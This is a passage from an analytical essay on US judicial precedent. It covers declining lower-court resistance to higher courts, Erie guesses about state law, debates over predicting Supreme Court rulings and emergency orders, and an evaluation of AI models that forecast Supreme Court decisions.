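| 1992 | 21 of 77 (27%) | 19 of 86 (22%) |
| 2002 | 16 of 126 (13%) | 23 of 88 (26%) |
| 2012 | 10 of 167 (6%) | 7 of 92 (8%) |

The early counts are small. The 67 percent for 1942 is eight of twelve precedents, and the thousand opinions sampled from 1932 to 1972 contain only 96 appeal-court precedents that a judge clearly followed or resisted. But the pooled resistance rate for those five sampled years is 57 percent, compared with 6 percent in 2012, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

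Judges resisted appeal-court precedents eight times in 1932 and ten times in 2012, and the count never rose above 21. The share of precedents they resisted fell sharply because the number they followed rose from ten to 157. The trend for the Supreme Court is less clear. Judges resisted 23 of its precedents in 2002, not far below the earlier average of 27, and the drop to seven appears only in the last sample.

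The change may be less dramatic than the article's title suggests. Judges in 1932 may have discussed an appeal-court precedent mainly when the parties disagreed about it, whereas judges in 2012 cited one for each routine step. The share of precedents they resisted would then fall even if judges thought as independently as ever. District courts also handle far more cases than before, so the total amount of written disagreement may have grown. Devins and Klein accept that changes in research and drafting could exaggerate the shift, but they strongly suspect that judges have also come to see their role differently. The counts are good evidence that opinions became more deferential, but weaker evidence of how the judges who wrote them were thinking.

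### Checks on the result

Trial judges became less likely to resist appeal-court precedents, even after Devins and Klein accounted for some changes in the cases. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors affect the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to control for the precedent's age, for criminal cases and prisoners' petitions, and for whether presidents of different parties had appointed the trial judge and the appeal judges. The odds that a judge would resist a precedent rather than follow it still fell by about 4 percent a year. For a typical precedent in a civil case, they estimated that the chance of resistance fell from 50 percent in 1962 to 15 percent in 2002.

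The trend remained after controlling for the number of cases per judge. In the three most recent samples, it also made no difference whether the court had officially published the opinion.

A larger dataset, covering citations to every Supreme Court decision, shows the same pattern in the appeal courts, where resistance to the justices' precedents began to fall steeply in the 1970s. The decline in the appeal courts matters more for percolation than the one in the trial courts, because the justices look mainly to the appeal courts for competing answers.

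No one appears to have directly replicated the district court count, but other work shows what it could miss. Hoffman, Izenman and Lidicker (2007), in *Docketology, District Courts, and Doctrine*, followed a thousand cases in four jurisdictions and found that only 3 percent of the judges' orders were fully reasoned opinions. A count of citations in opinions therefore covers a small and unusual part of what trial judges do. Judges can also depart from a precedent without admitting it. *Judicial Mistakes in Discovery* (2018) describes judges who failed to apply binding law on arbitration, class actions and other subjects, some deliberately and some by mistake. Judges who do this are less obedient than their citations suggest, but they don't give a higher court any reasons to consider.

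Devins and Klein decline to say whether the change was good or bad. Deference makes trial courts more predictable, but a judge who explains why a precedent does not apply makes the law clearer for the next person in a similar position.

### Five possible causes

Devins and Klein propose five causes. The first is electronic research. Lawyers used to find cases through digests arranged by topic, but now they search databases for words. They can find a helpful sentence from a higher court without reading the rest of the opinion, and a reader who doesn't know the facts of the case will struggle to say why the sentence should not apply.

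Judges also rely more on law clerks, usually recent graduates, to research and draft opinions. District judges could not hire clerks until 1936. They now typically have at least two, and in one survey 97 percent said their clerks reviewed the briefs and drafted documents on motions that can end a case. Clerks in their twenties may hesitate to challenge an appeals court where an experienced judge would not.

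The third cause is caseload. Civil filings in the district courts rose from 26,326 in 1932 to 230,750 in 2012, and the number of judges did not keep pace. Working out the limits of a precedent takes longer than citing it.

The fourth is the growth of the administrative state. Legislatures and agencies now make much of the law that judges once developed case by case, so trial judges may no longer see shaping the law as their job.

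Finally, the Supreme Court has asserted its authority over lower courts more firmly. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), it told them to follow its precedents even when its later decisions had undermined the reasoning behind them, because only the Supreme Court could overrule those precedents.

Devins and Klein are confident that these causes mattered together but unclear on how much each contributed. Caseload is the only one in their regression, and it had no clear effect. The dates help a little in judging the others. Resistance was already falling by 1982, so the 1989 ruling cannot have started the decline. The administrative state began its major expansion in the 1930s, yet trial judges kept resisting about half of the precedents they discussed until 1972. The growth in law clerks fits the timing better, since appeal judges gained a second clerk in 1969 and a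 third in 1979, just as resistance in their courts began to drop. But caseloads were climbing and computer databases were spreading in the same years, and samples taken ten years apart cannot separate the effects of causes that grew together.

If clerks and keyword search caused much of the decline, they are the closest parallel to AI, because both let a judge issue a well-supported opinion after reading less of the law behind it.

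### Obedience is different from prediction

A judge can obey precedent by following what the higher court has already decided, or can try to predict what it would decide today. Klein and Hume (2003), in *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*, point out that both approaches usually lead to the same result, because a court's past rulings are the best guide to its next one. The results can differ when the higher court is ready to abandon a precedent.

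In 1975, a trial judge who obeyed *Schwinn* would have struck down a manufacturer's restriction on its dealers. A judge who correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would overrule *Schwinn* in *Sylvania* would have looked for a way to distinguish the precedent, and Shepard's editors would have recorded that as resistance. The decline in resistance is therefore evidence that judges became more obedient, but it cannot show that they predict more. In its 1989 ruling, the Court even told lower courts not to act on a guess that it would overrule itself, although the law requires judges to predict in some other settings.

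Whether trial judges obey a higher court or predict its ruling, they leave their own view of the merits out of the opinion, so both practices have a similar effect on the court with the final say.

### Does fear of reversal make judges predict?

Judges would have a strong reason to predict a higher court's ruling if they feared being overruled, because a reversal can damage a judge's reputation and replace the judge's preferred rule with a worse one. Klein and Hume tested this on 450 appeal-court decisions from 1961 to 1990 about whether police searches were lawful. They used the facts of each search and a statistical model of the Supreme Court's past decisions to estimate how the justices would have ruled. The appeal courts' decisions matched these estimates 78.7 percent of the time.

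They reasoned that if fear explained this agreement, it should be highest in the cases the Supreme Court was most likely to review, such as those involving a conflict between circuits. But in the 52 cases where a decision against the justices' expected view had less than a 10 percent chance of review, the appeal courts matched that view 50 times. In the nine cases with the highest chance of review, they matched it only five times. The expected effect did not appear after accounting for the judges' politics and the clarity of the case. Fear may still have influenced some decisions, but it cannot account for most of the agreement.

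Appeal judges have little reason to fear reversal, however, because the Supreme Court reviews so few of their cases. District judges are more exposed because the losing party usually has a right to appeal. *An Examination of Strategic Anticipation of Appellate Court Preferences* (Boyd and Spriggs, 2009) tested whether district judges adjust to the appeal court above them. For 2,274 Supreme Court opinions, it counted how often the district courts in each circuit cited, followed or resisted the opinion each year until 2005. If district judges anticipate reversal, they should be more willing to follow a precedent they dislike when the appeal court is politically closer to it.

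Boyd and Spriggs found that district judges were more likely to follow precedents that suited their own politics. They had expected the appeal court's position to restrain the judges, but found no measurable effect. That agrees with Klein and Hume's result, but the test pooled all the district judges in a circuit, so it could have missed anticipation of the appeal court by individual judges or in particular kinds of case.

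Judges may follow higher courts mainly because they think the law requires it. *Judicial compliance in district courts* examines lawsuits that asked courts to hold shareholders responsible for a company's debts. It focuses on cases that were already under way when the appeal court ruled on the same issue, and uses the random assignment of appeal judges to isolate the effect of that ruling. District courts became 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to decide the same way. The effect did not differ significantly when the appeal court's ruling had reversed a district judge, which suggests that judges were responding to the new precedent more than to the threat of reversal.

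The main evidence on the other side is Olson and Rivero's *Appellate Court Influence over District Courts in the United States* (2022), which found that district judges' decisions in politically charged cases shifted when the political make-up of their appeals court changed, and shifted more where review and reversal were common. It found no sign that judges were trying to reduce their workload or win promotion.

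The average shift was small. Across 99,188 decisions, a one-point rise in the appeal court's liberalism score went with an increase of about six percentage points in the chance of a liberal ruling, and the link with reversal rates weakened in Olson and Rivero's strictest models. A more liberal appeal court also issues more liberal precedents, so some of the shift may be judges following those precedents. But because the study follows individual judges and measures who won, it could detect an adjustment that would not show up in Boyd and Spriggs's pooled citation counts.

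The threat of reversal may also grow if reversing a decision takes less work. *Reviewing Fast or Slow* (Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, 2025) models a higher court that can reverse without full briefing or oral argument. In the model, this power can make lower courts more compliant but can also distort their decisions.

Judges in the studies of real cases had only a rough sense of how a higher court would rule. A judge who ignores a vague risk of reversal might react differently to a forecast of a 90 percent chance of reversal.

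## When US judges are told to predict another court

Some American judges have to predict another court's decision. A federal judge who applies state law must estimate what that state's highest court would hold. Since 2025 the Supreme Court has also told lower courts to take its emergency orders into account in similar cases, although those orders rest partly on a prediction of how a lawsuit will end. Both settings show how judges reason when prediction is part of the job, and what reasoning then reaches the final authority, though neither involves AI.

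### The duty to guess state law

Many lawsuits raise no question of federal law but are heard in federal court, mostly because the parties come from different states. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court held that federal judges must decide these cases under state law, as the state's legislature or highest court has declared it. Later opinions explained that litigants should not be able to choose between state and federal courts to get a better rule, and that people with the same dispute should get the same treatment.

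The duty is hard to carry out when the state's highest court has never ruled on a question, or last did so generations ago. At first the Supreme Court required federal judges to follow any state decision on the point, even one from a lower court. Clerkin's *Predicated Predictions* describes how the Court moved away from that rule. Arthur Corbin, a law professor, argued in 1941 that a federal court should use "its judicial brains, not a pair of scissors and a paste pot". In 1956, when the Supreme Court applied a Vermont precedent from 1910, it noted that nothing in later Vermont law cast doubt on the precedent, which implied that federal judges could sometimes depart from an old ruling. By 1967 the Court described a federal court in this position as "in effect, sitting as a state court".

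The federal appeal courts took that to mean the state's highest court. If that court would now abandon its own precedent, the federal judge should too. Lawyers call these predictions Erie guesses.

Judges start with the decisions of the state's highest court, including remarks that were not needed for the result. They also read rulings by the state's lower courts, new statutes, legal scholarship and the restatements, which are summaries of legal rules by a body of lawyers and academics. They often look at how many other states have changed the rule. A few have read the past opinions of individual state justices to work out which of them would probably form a majority.

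### A wrong guess about a stolen painting

In *DeWeerth v. Baldinger*, the original owner of a stolen painting sued to get it back. New York limits the time for such claims, and its highest court, the Court of Appeals, had not decided whether owners who fail to search diligently for their property lose the benefit of a later deadline. In 1987, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York, predicted that the state court would require a diligent search and ruled against the owner.

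Four years later, in a case brought by the Guggenheim Foundation, the New York court rejected any such requirement. DeWeerth asked the federal courts to reopen her case, and in 1994 the Second Circuit refused, because it thought closed cases should stay closed. Clerkin draws on work by the law professor Doris Brogan to conclude that DeWeerth would have got a different result in a state court.

A wrong prediction can also affect other people's cases. In 2009 the Third Circuit predicted that the Pennsylvania Supreme Court would adopt a newer restatement of the law on defective products. The state court passed up chances to do so, but the Third Circuit kept applying the newer restatement as Pennsylvania law until the state court explicitly declined to adopt it in 2014.

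### How often the guesses hold up

Clerkin searched for every case in which a federal court predicted that a state's highest court would depart from its own precedent. He found 97 from the 1940s to the 2010s, 54 by district courts and 43 by appeals courts. The state courts later agreed with the federal prediction in 46 cases and rejected it in 21. They had not yet ruled on the issue in the other 30.

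Federal judges were therefore right in about 69 percent of the predictions that a state court tested. Clerkin prefers 47 percent, which counts the untested predictions as failures, because state and federal courts may still be applying different rules on those questions. Neither figure measures the accuracy of Erie guesses in general, because the count leaves out guesses on questions with no precedent, such as the one in *DeWeerth*, and every case in which a federal judge considered a departure and decided against it.

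The state courts also ruled late, about eight years after the prediction on average, and sometimes for reasons the federal judge had not foreseen. In 1973 a federal court in Ohio predicted that a careless accident victim could still sue a railway that had failed to sound a required warning. The Ohio Supreme Court reached a compatible result ten years later, but only after the legislature had changed how Ohio law treats careless victims in general.

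Some of the agreement may reflect persuasion as well as accurate prediction. In a 1992 case about one of its own older holdings, the Mississippi Supreme Court noted that a federal appeals court had questioned the holding, and added, "We agree." The federal judges' task was to predict, but they had to justify their prediction in a written opinion, and the state court could use their reasons. An Erie guess with written reasons gives the final court much more to work with than a percentage would.

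But rewarding accuracy could make those opinions less useful. The most common reason judges gave for predicting a change, in 39 of the 97 cases, was that the law had changed almost everywhere else. The state court later agreed in 49 percent of those 39 cases. It agreed in 45 percent of the cases where judges also argued that the new rule was better policy. The rate was highest, at 57 percent, when judges argued that the precedent was simply very old.

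These gaps amount to a handful of cases, and Clerkin warns that one new ruling could shift the figures noticeably. He still advises judges to predict a change only when they can use the methods with the best record. A judge who took that advice would have less reason to argue about which rule is better. The state court would find an outside judge's arguments harder to replace than a count of other states' rules, which it can do itself.

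### Cases the state court never sees

The losing party in a federal court can appeal only to a higher federal court. An Erie guess therefore settles the dispute without review by the state's highest court, which has the last word on state law. The guess may also attract similar cases. If federal judges predict a rule that helps plaintiffs while state courts still apply the old one, plaintiffs who can choose will sue in federal court.

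The gaps between prediction and answer can be very long, as these examples from Clerkin's data show.

| State | What the federal court predicted | Next ruling by the state's highest court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | A departure from an 1897 precedent (1985) | 1985 | Agreed |
| Mississippi | Injured people could sue a manufacturer they had no contract with (1957) | 1966 | Agreed |
| Vermont | A new test for which state's law applies (1972) | 1997 | Agreed |
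| Florida | A new test for which state's law governs a contract (1990) | 2006 | Rejected |
| Alabama | A new test for which state's law governs a contract (1966) | 1991 | Rejected |
| Pennsylvania | New businesses could recover lost profits (1992) | None by 2021 | Untested |

A long gap does not prove that federal courts drew the cases away, because some questions rarely come up. In 1979 a federal court declined to follow a 78-year-old South Carolina precedent on excessive interest, and more than forty years later the state court had still not needed to return to the subject. Disputes between residents of the same state usually stay in state court, so the state's judges keep hearing most ordinary questions. The loss is likely greatest in fields where the parties often come from different states, such as insurance and product liability. Clerkin's data show that litigants could shop for a court,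 but not how many did.

Certification lets a federal court avoid guessing by sending the state's highest court a formal question about state law, waiting for the answer and applying it to the case. (Coenen and Davis's certified questions would go the other way, from the Supreme Court down to the circuits.) The parties have to wait, but they get the state court's answer in their own case rather than years later in someone else's. The state court also gets to answer a question from a live dispute that would otherwise not have reached it.

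Bradford Clark, a law professor, argues on constitutional grounds that federal courts should certify more questions to state courts. Federal courts have no power to make state law, he says, and they make it whenever they apply a rule that the state's own courts do not. On his view, even a careful, well-argued guess exceeds the court's authority if it turns out to be wrong.

### Should lower courts predict the Supreme Court?

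Erie guesses are necessary because the case is being heard outside the state court system, which has the final say on state law. It is more controversial for a lower federal court to predict the decisions of the Supreme Court, its own superior. Evan Caminker defended the practice in *Precedent and Prediction* (1994). According to Abramowicz's *Predictive Decisionmaking* (2006), Caminker argued that lower courts should assess what higher courts would probably decide on appeal, instead of assessing for themselves what the decision ought to be.

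Nina Varsava, a legal philosopher, defends this position on grounds of fairness. She thinks lower courts should follow the Supreme Court's future decisions if it is going to decide a type of case in a certain way whatever they do now, so that today's litigants get equal treatment. Abramowicz adds that where decision-makers differ widely, a prediction can average their likely decisions and so make results more consistent. But he also sees a weakness in Erie guesses, because judges who predict badly suffer at most a small loss of reputation, whereas car insurers lose money when they misjudge a driver.

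Michael Dorf, who wrote about this question at about the same time as Caminker, thinks that prediction is usually the wrong task for a judge. In *SCOTUS Mind-reading Part 2*, Dorf (2016) contrasts judges with lawyers who advise clients. A client wants to know what a court will do, so a good lawyer considers the particular judges' attitudes, but a judge has to ask what the law requires. Dorf accepts that judges may properly predict other judges in a few settings.

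He particularly objects to predictions that count the votes of individual judges. For example, a federal court in Iowa predicted in 1976 that the Iowa Supreme Court would not apply a statute, because justices who now formed a majority had already written that it was unconstitutional or unwise. The federal appeals court disagreed and applied the statute. Four years later the Iowa court struck it down.

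The head count predicted the outcome better, but Dorf's objection does not depend on accuracy. He fears that people will come to see law as the personal preferences of whoever holds office. Such a prediction also gives the final court no new information. The Iowa justices, for example, already knew what they had written about the statute.

### The ban on overruling the Supreme Court in advance

Dorf rejects the Supreme Court's 1989 rule in *Rodriguez de Quijas* that lower courts may not treat its precedents as overruled before it overrules them. Caminker, who defends prediction, thought the rule justified, so Dorf, who criticizes prediction, would give lower courts more freedom here. In *Child porn, 6th Amendment and Anticipatory Overrulings* (2008), a post on his blog Dorf on Law, he says a lower court may conclude that the law has changed if it gets there by the same kind of legal reasoning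 the Supreme Court would use. The judge is then interpreting all the cases, old and new, without guessing how anyone will vote. Dorf adds that as the justices take fewer cases, lower courts have the last word more often, and the people in those cases deserve the judge's best understanding of current law.

The Court has held to its rule even when overruling the precedent in question. In *Agostini v. Felton* (1997), it overruled an earlier decision on public-school teachers in religious schools but said that the trial judge had been right to follow it. In another 1997 case, *State Oil v. Khan*, it overruled an antitrust precedent that Judge Richard Posner had obeyed while complaining of its "increasingly wobbly" foundations. Posner's opinion suggests that lower-court judges can follow a precedent and still tell the justices what is wrong with it.

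The ban does prevent lower courts from sending a more forceful kind of signal. *Predicting, Up and Down* gives the example of *Barnette*, a dispute over compulsory flag salutes in West Virginia schools. The Supreme Court had upheld compulsory salutes in 1940. A lower court correctly predicted that the justices' thinking had shifted and ruled for the children, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1943. Under the 1989 rule, the lower court would have had to rule against the children and leave it to the justices to overturn their 1940 decision.

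People who argue about the "predictive model" of judging often have different practices in mind. The Volokh Conspiracy's *(When) Should Lower Courts Try to Predict Supreme Court Rulings?*, a post by the law professor William Baude, separates four claims:

1. Lower courts may treat a Supreme Court precedent as overruled before the justices overrule it.
2. They should apply precedent differently when new justices join the Court.
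3. They may apply it differently, or not at all, in cases the Supreme Court has no power to review.
4. They should follow the general drift of the Court's decisions in a field, as well as the specific holdings.

A judge can accept one of these and reject the others. Baude strongly favours the first, despite the Court's rule, and generally favours the third. He is more open to the fourth than to the second. Only the second depends on who sits on the Court, so it most closely resembles the head counts Dorf criticises.

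Baude also suggests that judges could follow a forecast of the higher court's decision only when it was clear, to spare litigants a likely reversal, and otherwise rely on legal principle. They would then still reason independently on many new questions, but on fewer if a machine offered a confident forecast for nearly every case.

### An emergency order as a guess about future law

The Supreme Court sometimes acts in a case long before it decides who is right. Most emergency applications ask it for a temporary injunction or a stay that freezes a lower court's injunction, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The justices usually decide these applications quickly, without oral argument, and often give no reasons. Vladeck, in *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*, counted 25 grants of emergency relief from the start of the term in October 2024 to late July 2025, a record for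 a single term. A ProPublica analysis, which appears on Techdirt's *emergency docket* page, found that in the same term the Court for the first time decided more cases through emergency applications than after oral argument.

When the justices decide whether to grant a stay, they have to consider, among other things, who is likely to win in the end. In *The Foreshadow Docket*, Huang infers that the order is a guess about what the law will be. He compares it to a draft opinion, which the Court can revise at any time. He argues that when the justices signal that they may depart from precedent, they have not yet changed the law and may never do so.

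Lower courts also have to predict a decision when they consider temporary relief, and Huang asks whose decision that should be. In a final ruling, a judge should apply existing precedent. If a party wants a stay while it seeks Supreme Court review, the judge needs to estimate what the justices will do, so their order in a parallel case is relevant. A preliminary injunction is more difficult because it protects one side until the trial court's final decision, so the judge is predicting his or her own later ruling. The justices' guess in a parallel case matters to that prediction only if they are likely to change the law before the judge rules, and even then Huang thinks the judge could more simply rely on existing precedent.

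Huang's distinction preserves some independent judgment, because a trial judge who asks how they will rule after hearing the evidence must consider the merits. They could skip the merits if they asked only what the justices have signalled.

The Alabama redistricting case shows what can go wrong if judges treat a Supreme Court stay as a forecast of its final ruling. A federal district court blocked the state's congressional map because it probably violated the Voting Rights Act by diluting Black residents' votes. In 2022 the Supreme Court stayed that injunction. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, said the stay rested on an "untested and unexplained view that the law needs to change". In 2023, after full briefing and argument, the Court upheld the same injunction. A judge elsewhere who had read the stay as a sign that the Court would weaken voting-rights law would have been wrong, and might have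 let an unlawful map stand in the meantime.

The stay was an ambiguous signal, however. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, wrote that it was not a ruling on the merits. He relied largely on the principle that federal courts should avoid changing election rules shortly before a vote, and he thought both sides had a fair prospect of winning. The case is therefore better evidence that outsiders can misread an unexplained order than that the justices misjudged their own future decision.

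Huang gives two immigration cases in which the federal government lost at the emergency stage and later won. But a 2021 study by Trevor McFadden and Vetan Kapoor found that, outside death-penalty cases, a Supreme Court stay predicted the final result in virtually every case. The study predates the reversals in the Alabama and immigration cases, and it could not cover disputes that ended before a final ruling. Even so, a grant of emergency relief has probably been a good predictor, which is unsurprising because the justices who grant it are also the ones who would decide the case.

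### From signal to instruction

In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court issued a briefly explained order that let President Donald Trump keep members of two independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissal. Members of a third agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, then brought a similar challenge. The district court considered *Wilcox* when it refused them temporary relief, but later ruled that they should get their jobs back. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, left that ruling in place, and Judge James Wynn explained at some length why *Wilcox* did not settle the matter.

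The Supreme Court disagreed in *Trump v. Boyle* in July 2025, saying that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case. It accepted that interim orders do not conclusively decide the merits, but said they "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". Equitable discretion is a judge's power to weigh fairness and practical harm when deciding whether to grant an injunction.

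Vladeck objects that judges can't tell which cases are alike without knowing why the justices acted. Suppose the Court stays an order that restored a government grant, and gives no reasons. The justices may think the government acted lawfully, or that the people who sued had no right to bring the case. The next plaintiffs might easily overcome the second problem but not the first. By Vladeck's count, the Court had granted the Trump administration emergency relief seven times since early May 2025 without explanation. He also recalls Alito saying in a 2021 speech that "a ruling on an emergency application is not a precedent".

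A month after *Boyle*, the Court partly granted another application, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, a dispute over cancelled research grants. Justice Neil Gorsuch accused the district judge of defying an earlier emergency order on a related issue, and wrote that judges who disagree with the Court's decisions are "never free to defy them". Only Kavanaugh joined that opinion, so it carries less weight than the statement in *Boyle*, which came from the Court. Even so, a trial judge would have trouble missing the warning. In October, Reason (2025) relayed a New York Times report in which more than three dozen federal judges said the Court's brief orders had left them confused about how to proceed.

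### Which orders should bind

McFadden and Kapoor, in *A Response to The Foreshadow Docket*, reject Huang's comparison with a draft. McFadden is a federal trial judge, and Kapoor is a Justice Department lawyer. They sort emergency decisions by the reasons given. If the Court grants an application and a majority supports an opinion, lower courts must follow that opinion. A grant without a majority opinion is precedent only for what the justices must have decided to grant relief. An unexplained refusal generally has no weight as precedent.

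Their best evidence is that courts already treat emergency rulings as precedent. In a 2022 decision on climate regulation, the Supreme Court discussed two emergency rulings among its examples of "our precedent". *Purcell v. Gonzalez*, a 2006 emergency decision on election rules, had 490 citations by October 2025. But those rulings all came with opinions, and Vladeck agrees that legal analysis in a majority opinion can bind lower courts. In practice, the two sides disagree mostly about orders with little or no reasoning. The test of what the justices "must have decided" may be hard to apply to such orders, because when an order has several possible grounds, lower courts can't tell from it which one the justices chose.

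Others dispute whether judges should consider such signals at all. Lawrence Solum, a legal theorist, said in 2021 that predictions of what the Supreme Court will do "are not law", and that lower courts breach their duty when they decide cases on that basis. Richard Re, another law professor, would let lower courts follow certain signals from a majority of the justices where existing precedent leaves room. Re's position would limit the damage to precedent but do less to protect independent reasoning, because the justices have most to learn from lower courts on questions that precedent leaves open.

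Kavanaugh acknowledged that drawback in *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), writing that an early written opinion on the likely outcome can have a "lock-in effect" and "hamper percolation across other lower courts". But a year later, in *Trump v. CASA*, he emphasised the need for the Supreme Court to give the whole country one interim answer, because a final ruling on a major new statute or presidential policy can take years.

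Together, these opinions show that the justices face a dilemma when they issue emergency orders. If they explain an order, other courts may stop examining the question for themselves. If they withhold their reasons to avoid that, other courts have to guess them. Before *Boyle*, judges in other cases were still fairly free to work through the merits when the justices gave no reasons. They now have much less of that freedom, because even a thinly explained order can control similar cases.

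### The dispute since *Boyle*

In March 2026, more than 175 former federal and state judges filed a brief in *Noem v. Dahlia Doe*, a case about temporary protection from deportation for Syrians in the United States. The Trump administration had claimed that lower courts were flouting the Supreme Court's emergency orders. According to SoCal Appellate's *Stare decisis amicus brief* (2026), the former judges replied that unexplained orders should not bind other district courts in different cases, which would mean that a judge who rules differently in such a case is not flouting them.

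The justices have continued the argument in public. Kavanaugh defended the Court's practice in March, at a joint appearance with Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. In April, Jackson criticised "scratch-paper" orders that fail to acknowledge the harm they may cause (Berg, 2026, *Justice Jackson Slams Court's 'Oblivious' Emergency Orders*). She has also said that unexplained orders risk diminishing the role of lower courts (Bloomberg Government, *Jackson Says Court's Emergency Orders Risk 'Zombie' Proceedings*). The Court's language still causes confusion even when it follows a standard form. In September 2026 the justices froze a district court's order about Missouri's congressional map, and Vladeck (2026), in *249. The Language of Supreme Court Stays*, found many people unsure exactly what the justices had stayed.

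Judges on the Fourth Circuit have split over the same issue. Bloomberg Government's *Appellate Judges Trade Barbs Over Supreme Court Emergency Docket* describes an opinion in which Judge Wynn criticised colleagues who treated interim orders as binding. He warned lower courts not to fill gaps in the Supreme Court's reasoning "with our own assumptions about what must have been decided". A colleague called this a "rhetorical assault upon the Supreme Court".

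Wynn was defending reasoned decisions and public confidence in the courts, but his warning also applies to what the justices learn from lower courts. A lower court that supplies reasons for an unexplained Supreme Court order may write a long and careful opinion. If the case later returns to the Supreme Court, that opinion will give the justices a guess about their own earlier thinking instead of the lower court's view of the question.

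## Models that forecast the US Supreme Court

A judge who reads an unexplained emergency order has to guess what the justices were thinking. Forecasting software instead estimates the probability of a given ruling. The best-documented model, which Stiglitz described in April 2026, correctly predicted 82 percent of the Supreme Court's decisions in the term that began in October 2024. Whether such a model could replace the reasoning of lower courts depends on what information it uses and how much more accurate it is than a much simpler guess.

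### How the forecaster works

Stiglitz collected the Court's argued cases from the 2010 to 2024 terms, about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes by individual justices. He trained the model on the terms up to 2023 and tested it on the 2024 term. Cases in the same term share circumstances, such as the president's attitude to the Court, so training on some of the 2024 cases would have given the model an unfair advantage in predicting the rest.

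A forecast takes four steps:

1. Stiglitz gathers the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. He leaves out press commentary and the date of the ruling, since a long wait can reveal that the justices are divided.
2. Language models turn these documents into a structured summary. It covers the legal issue, the consequences of each possible rule, and how often each justice questioned each side.
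3. The summary goes to a version of Llama 3.1, a freely available language model, that Stiglitz has trained further on the justices' past votes. It gives the probability that each justice will vote to reverse the lower court.
4. A simulation uses those probabilities to draw nine votes, and repeats this 10,000 times, allowing for justices who tend to vote together. If the lower court loses in 6,500 of the runs, the forecast is a 65 percent chance of reversal.

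Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the test term began, so its training data could not have included the rulings it was tested on. The language models that wrote the summaries may be newer. If their training data covered the outcomes, the summaries could have contained hints.

### What 82 percent is worth

The Supreme Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, because the justices tend to pick cases they suspect the lower court got wrong. A rule that always predicts reversal will therefore be right most of the time. Stiglitz compared his model with this rule, with a statistical model that Daniel Katz and colleagues published in 2017, and with FantasySCOTUS, a website that combines predictions from human players.

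| Forecaster in the 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Human players on FantasySCOTUS | 80% | 76% |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 68% | 75% |
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% |

The Court reversed the lower court in 41 of the 56 test cases. Stiglitz's figures imply that the model predicted 46 of the 56 correctly. It predicted that the Court would affirm in only nine cases, and was right in seven of them. In the other 47 it made the same prediction as the always-reverse rule, so its whole advantage over that rule comes from nine cases, which are too few to rule out luck.

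The human players predicted more votes correctly than the model but fewer cases. This can happen because a forecaster who gets one justice wrong in a 5 to 4 decision has eight of the nine votes right but may still name the wrong winner. The model predicted about three more cases correctly than the players, even though the players could read commentary and change their predictions until shortly before the ruling.

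They may also be a weaker benchmark than they used to be. Josh Blackman, the law professor who founded FantasySCOTUS, writes in *Justice Alito*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that interest in the game has faded, partly because recent appointments have made the Court easier to predict. He adds that AI has "completely obliterated" the forecasting algorithm he helped develop.

### When a probability can be trusted

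A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 votes a 70 percent chance of being a vote to reverse, about 70 of them should be. To check calibration, Stiglitz sorted the forecasts into ten bands and compared each band's average forecast with the actual share of votes to reverse. The typical gap was about six percentage points, which is respectable.

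Calibration alone is weak evidence of skill, however. A forecaster who gave every vote in the test term a 65 percent chance of reversal would be almost perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular case. The Brier score reflects calibration, but it also improves when forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with reversal counted as 1 and affirmance as 0, so lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the justice votes to reverse and 0.49 if not.

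The model scored 0.17 on votes. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of reversal. A more sensible comparison is with a forecaster who always gives reversal a 65 percent chance, who would score about 0.23. The model still does better, but by a much smaller margin.

Judges would find confident forecasts the hardest to ignore. When the model gave a result a probability of at least 75 percent, it was right every time. A calibrated model would be wrong in a few such cases, so the perfect record is probably due in part to the small sample. Still, a lower-court judge who saw that record would need a strong reason to expect the Supreme Court to depart from a confident forecast.

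### A forecast that needs the lower courts

The model's forecasts depend heavily on work other people have already done. By the time oral argument ends, a lower court has explained its decision, lawyers have attacked and defended it in their briefs, and the justices have questioned both sides. Without the oral argument, the model got 40 of the 56 cases right, one fewer than the always-reverse rule.

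This makes the skateboard example harder to bring about than the headline figure suggests. An appeal judge who faces a new question has no Supreme Court briefs or argument to give the model, and has not yet written the decision that the model would use. The model's data also cover only cases that the justices chose to hear. Stiglitz notes that comparing these with cases that ended in the appeal courts would require a model that uses only information common to both. He calls the appeal courts a promising next step, because they decide many more cases and precedent constrains them more tightly.

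A 2026 ruling on President Donald Trump's tariffs illustrates the dependence on earlier reasoning. Neal Katyal, who argued against the tariffs, later said that AI had predicted the justices' questions "almost verbatim" and even what their opinions would look like (Fischer, *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns*). A post on LexBlog examines one of his examples, a forecast that Chief Justice John Roberts would accept the challengers' main theory. On that point, Roberts's opinion closely tracked an earlier opinion by a trial judge, Rudolph Contreras, so anyone predicting Roberts's view could have found the reasoning there.

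Katyal describes a tool he used as an advocate in one case. Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions* (2026) presents a more systematic test. An AI simulator receives the facts, the legal question and the argument so far, then predicts what a particular justice will say next. The test uses 20 measures of how realistic the simulated questions are and how useful they would be for practice.

### Where newer models do well

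Stiglitz mentions another team, led by Amit Haim, that prompted general-purpose language models instead of training one on past votes. Those models correctly predicted 76 to 82 percent of cases in the 2023 term, slightly fewer than the human players did that year. Specialised training may therefore not be essential.

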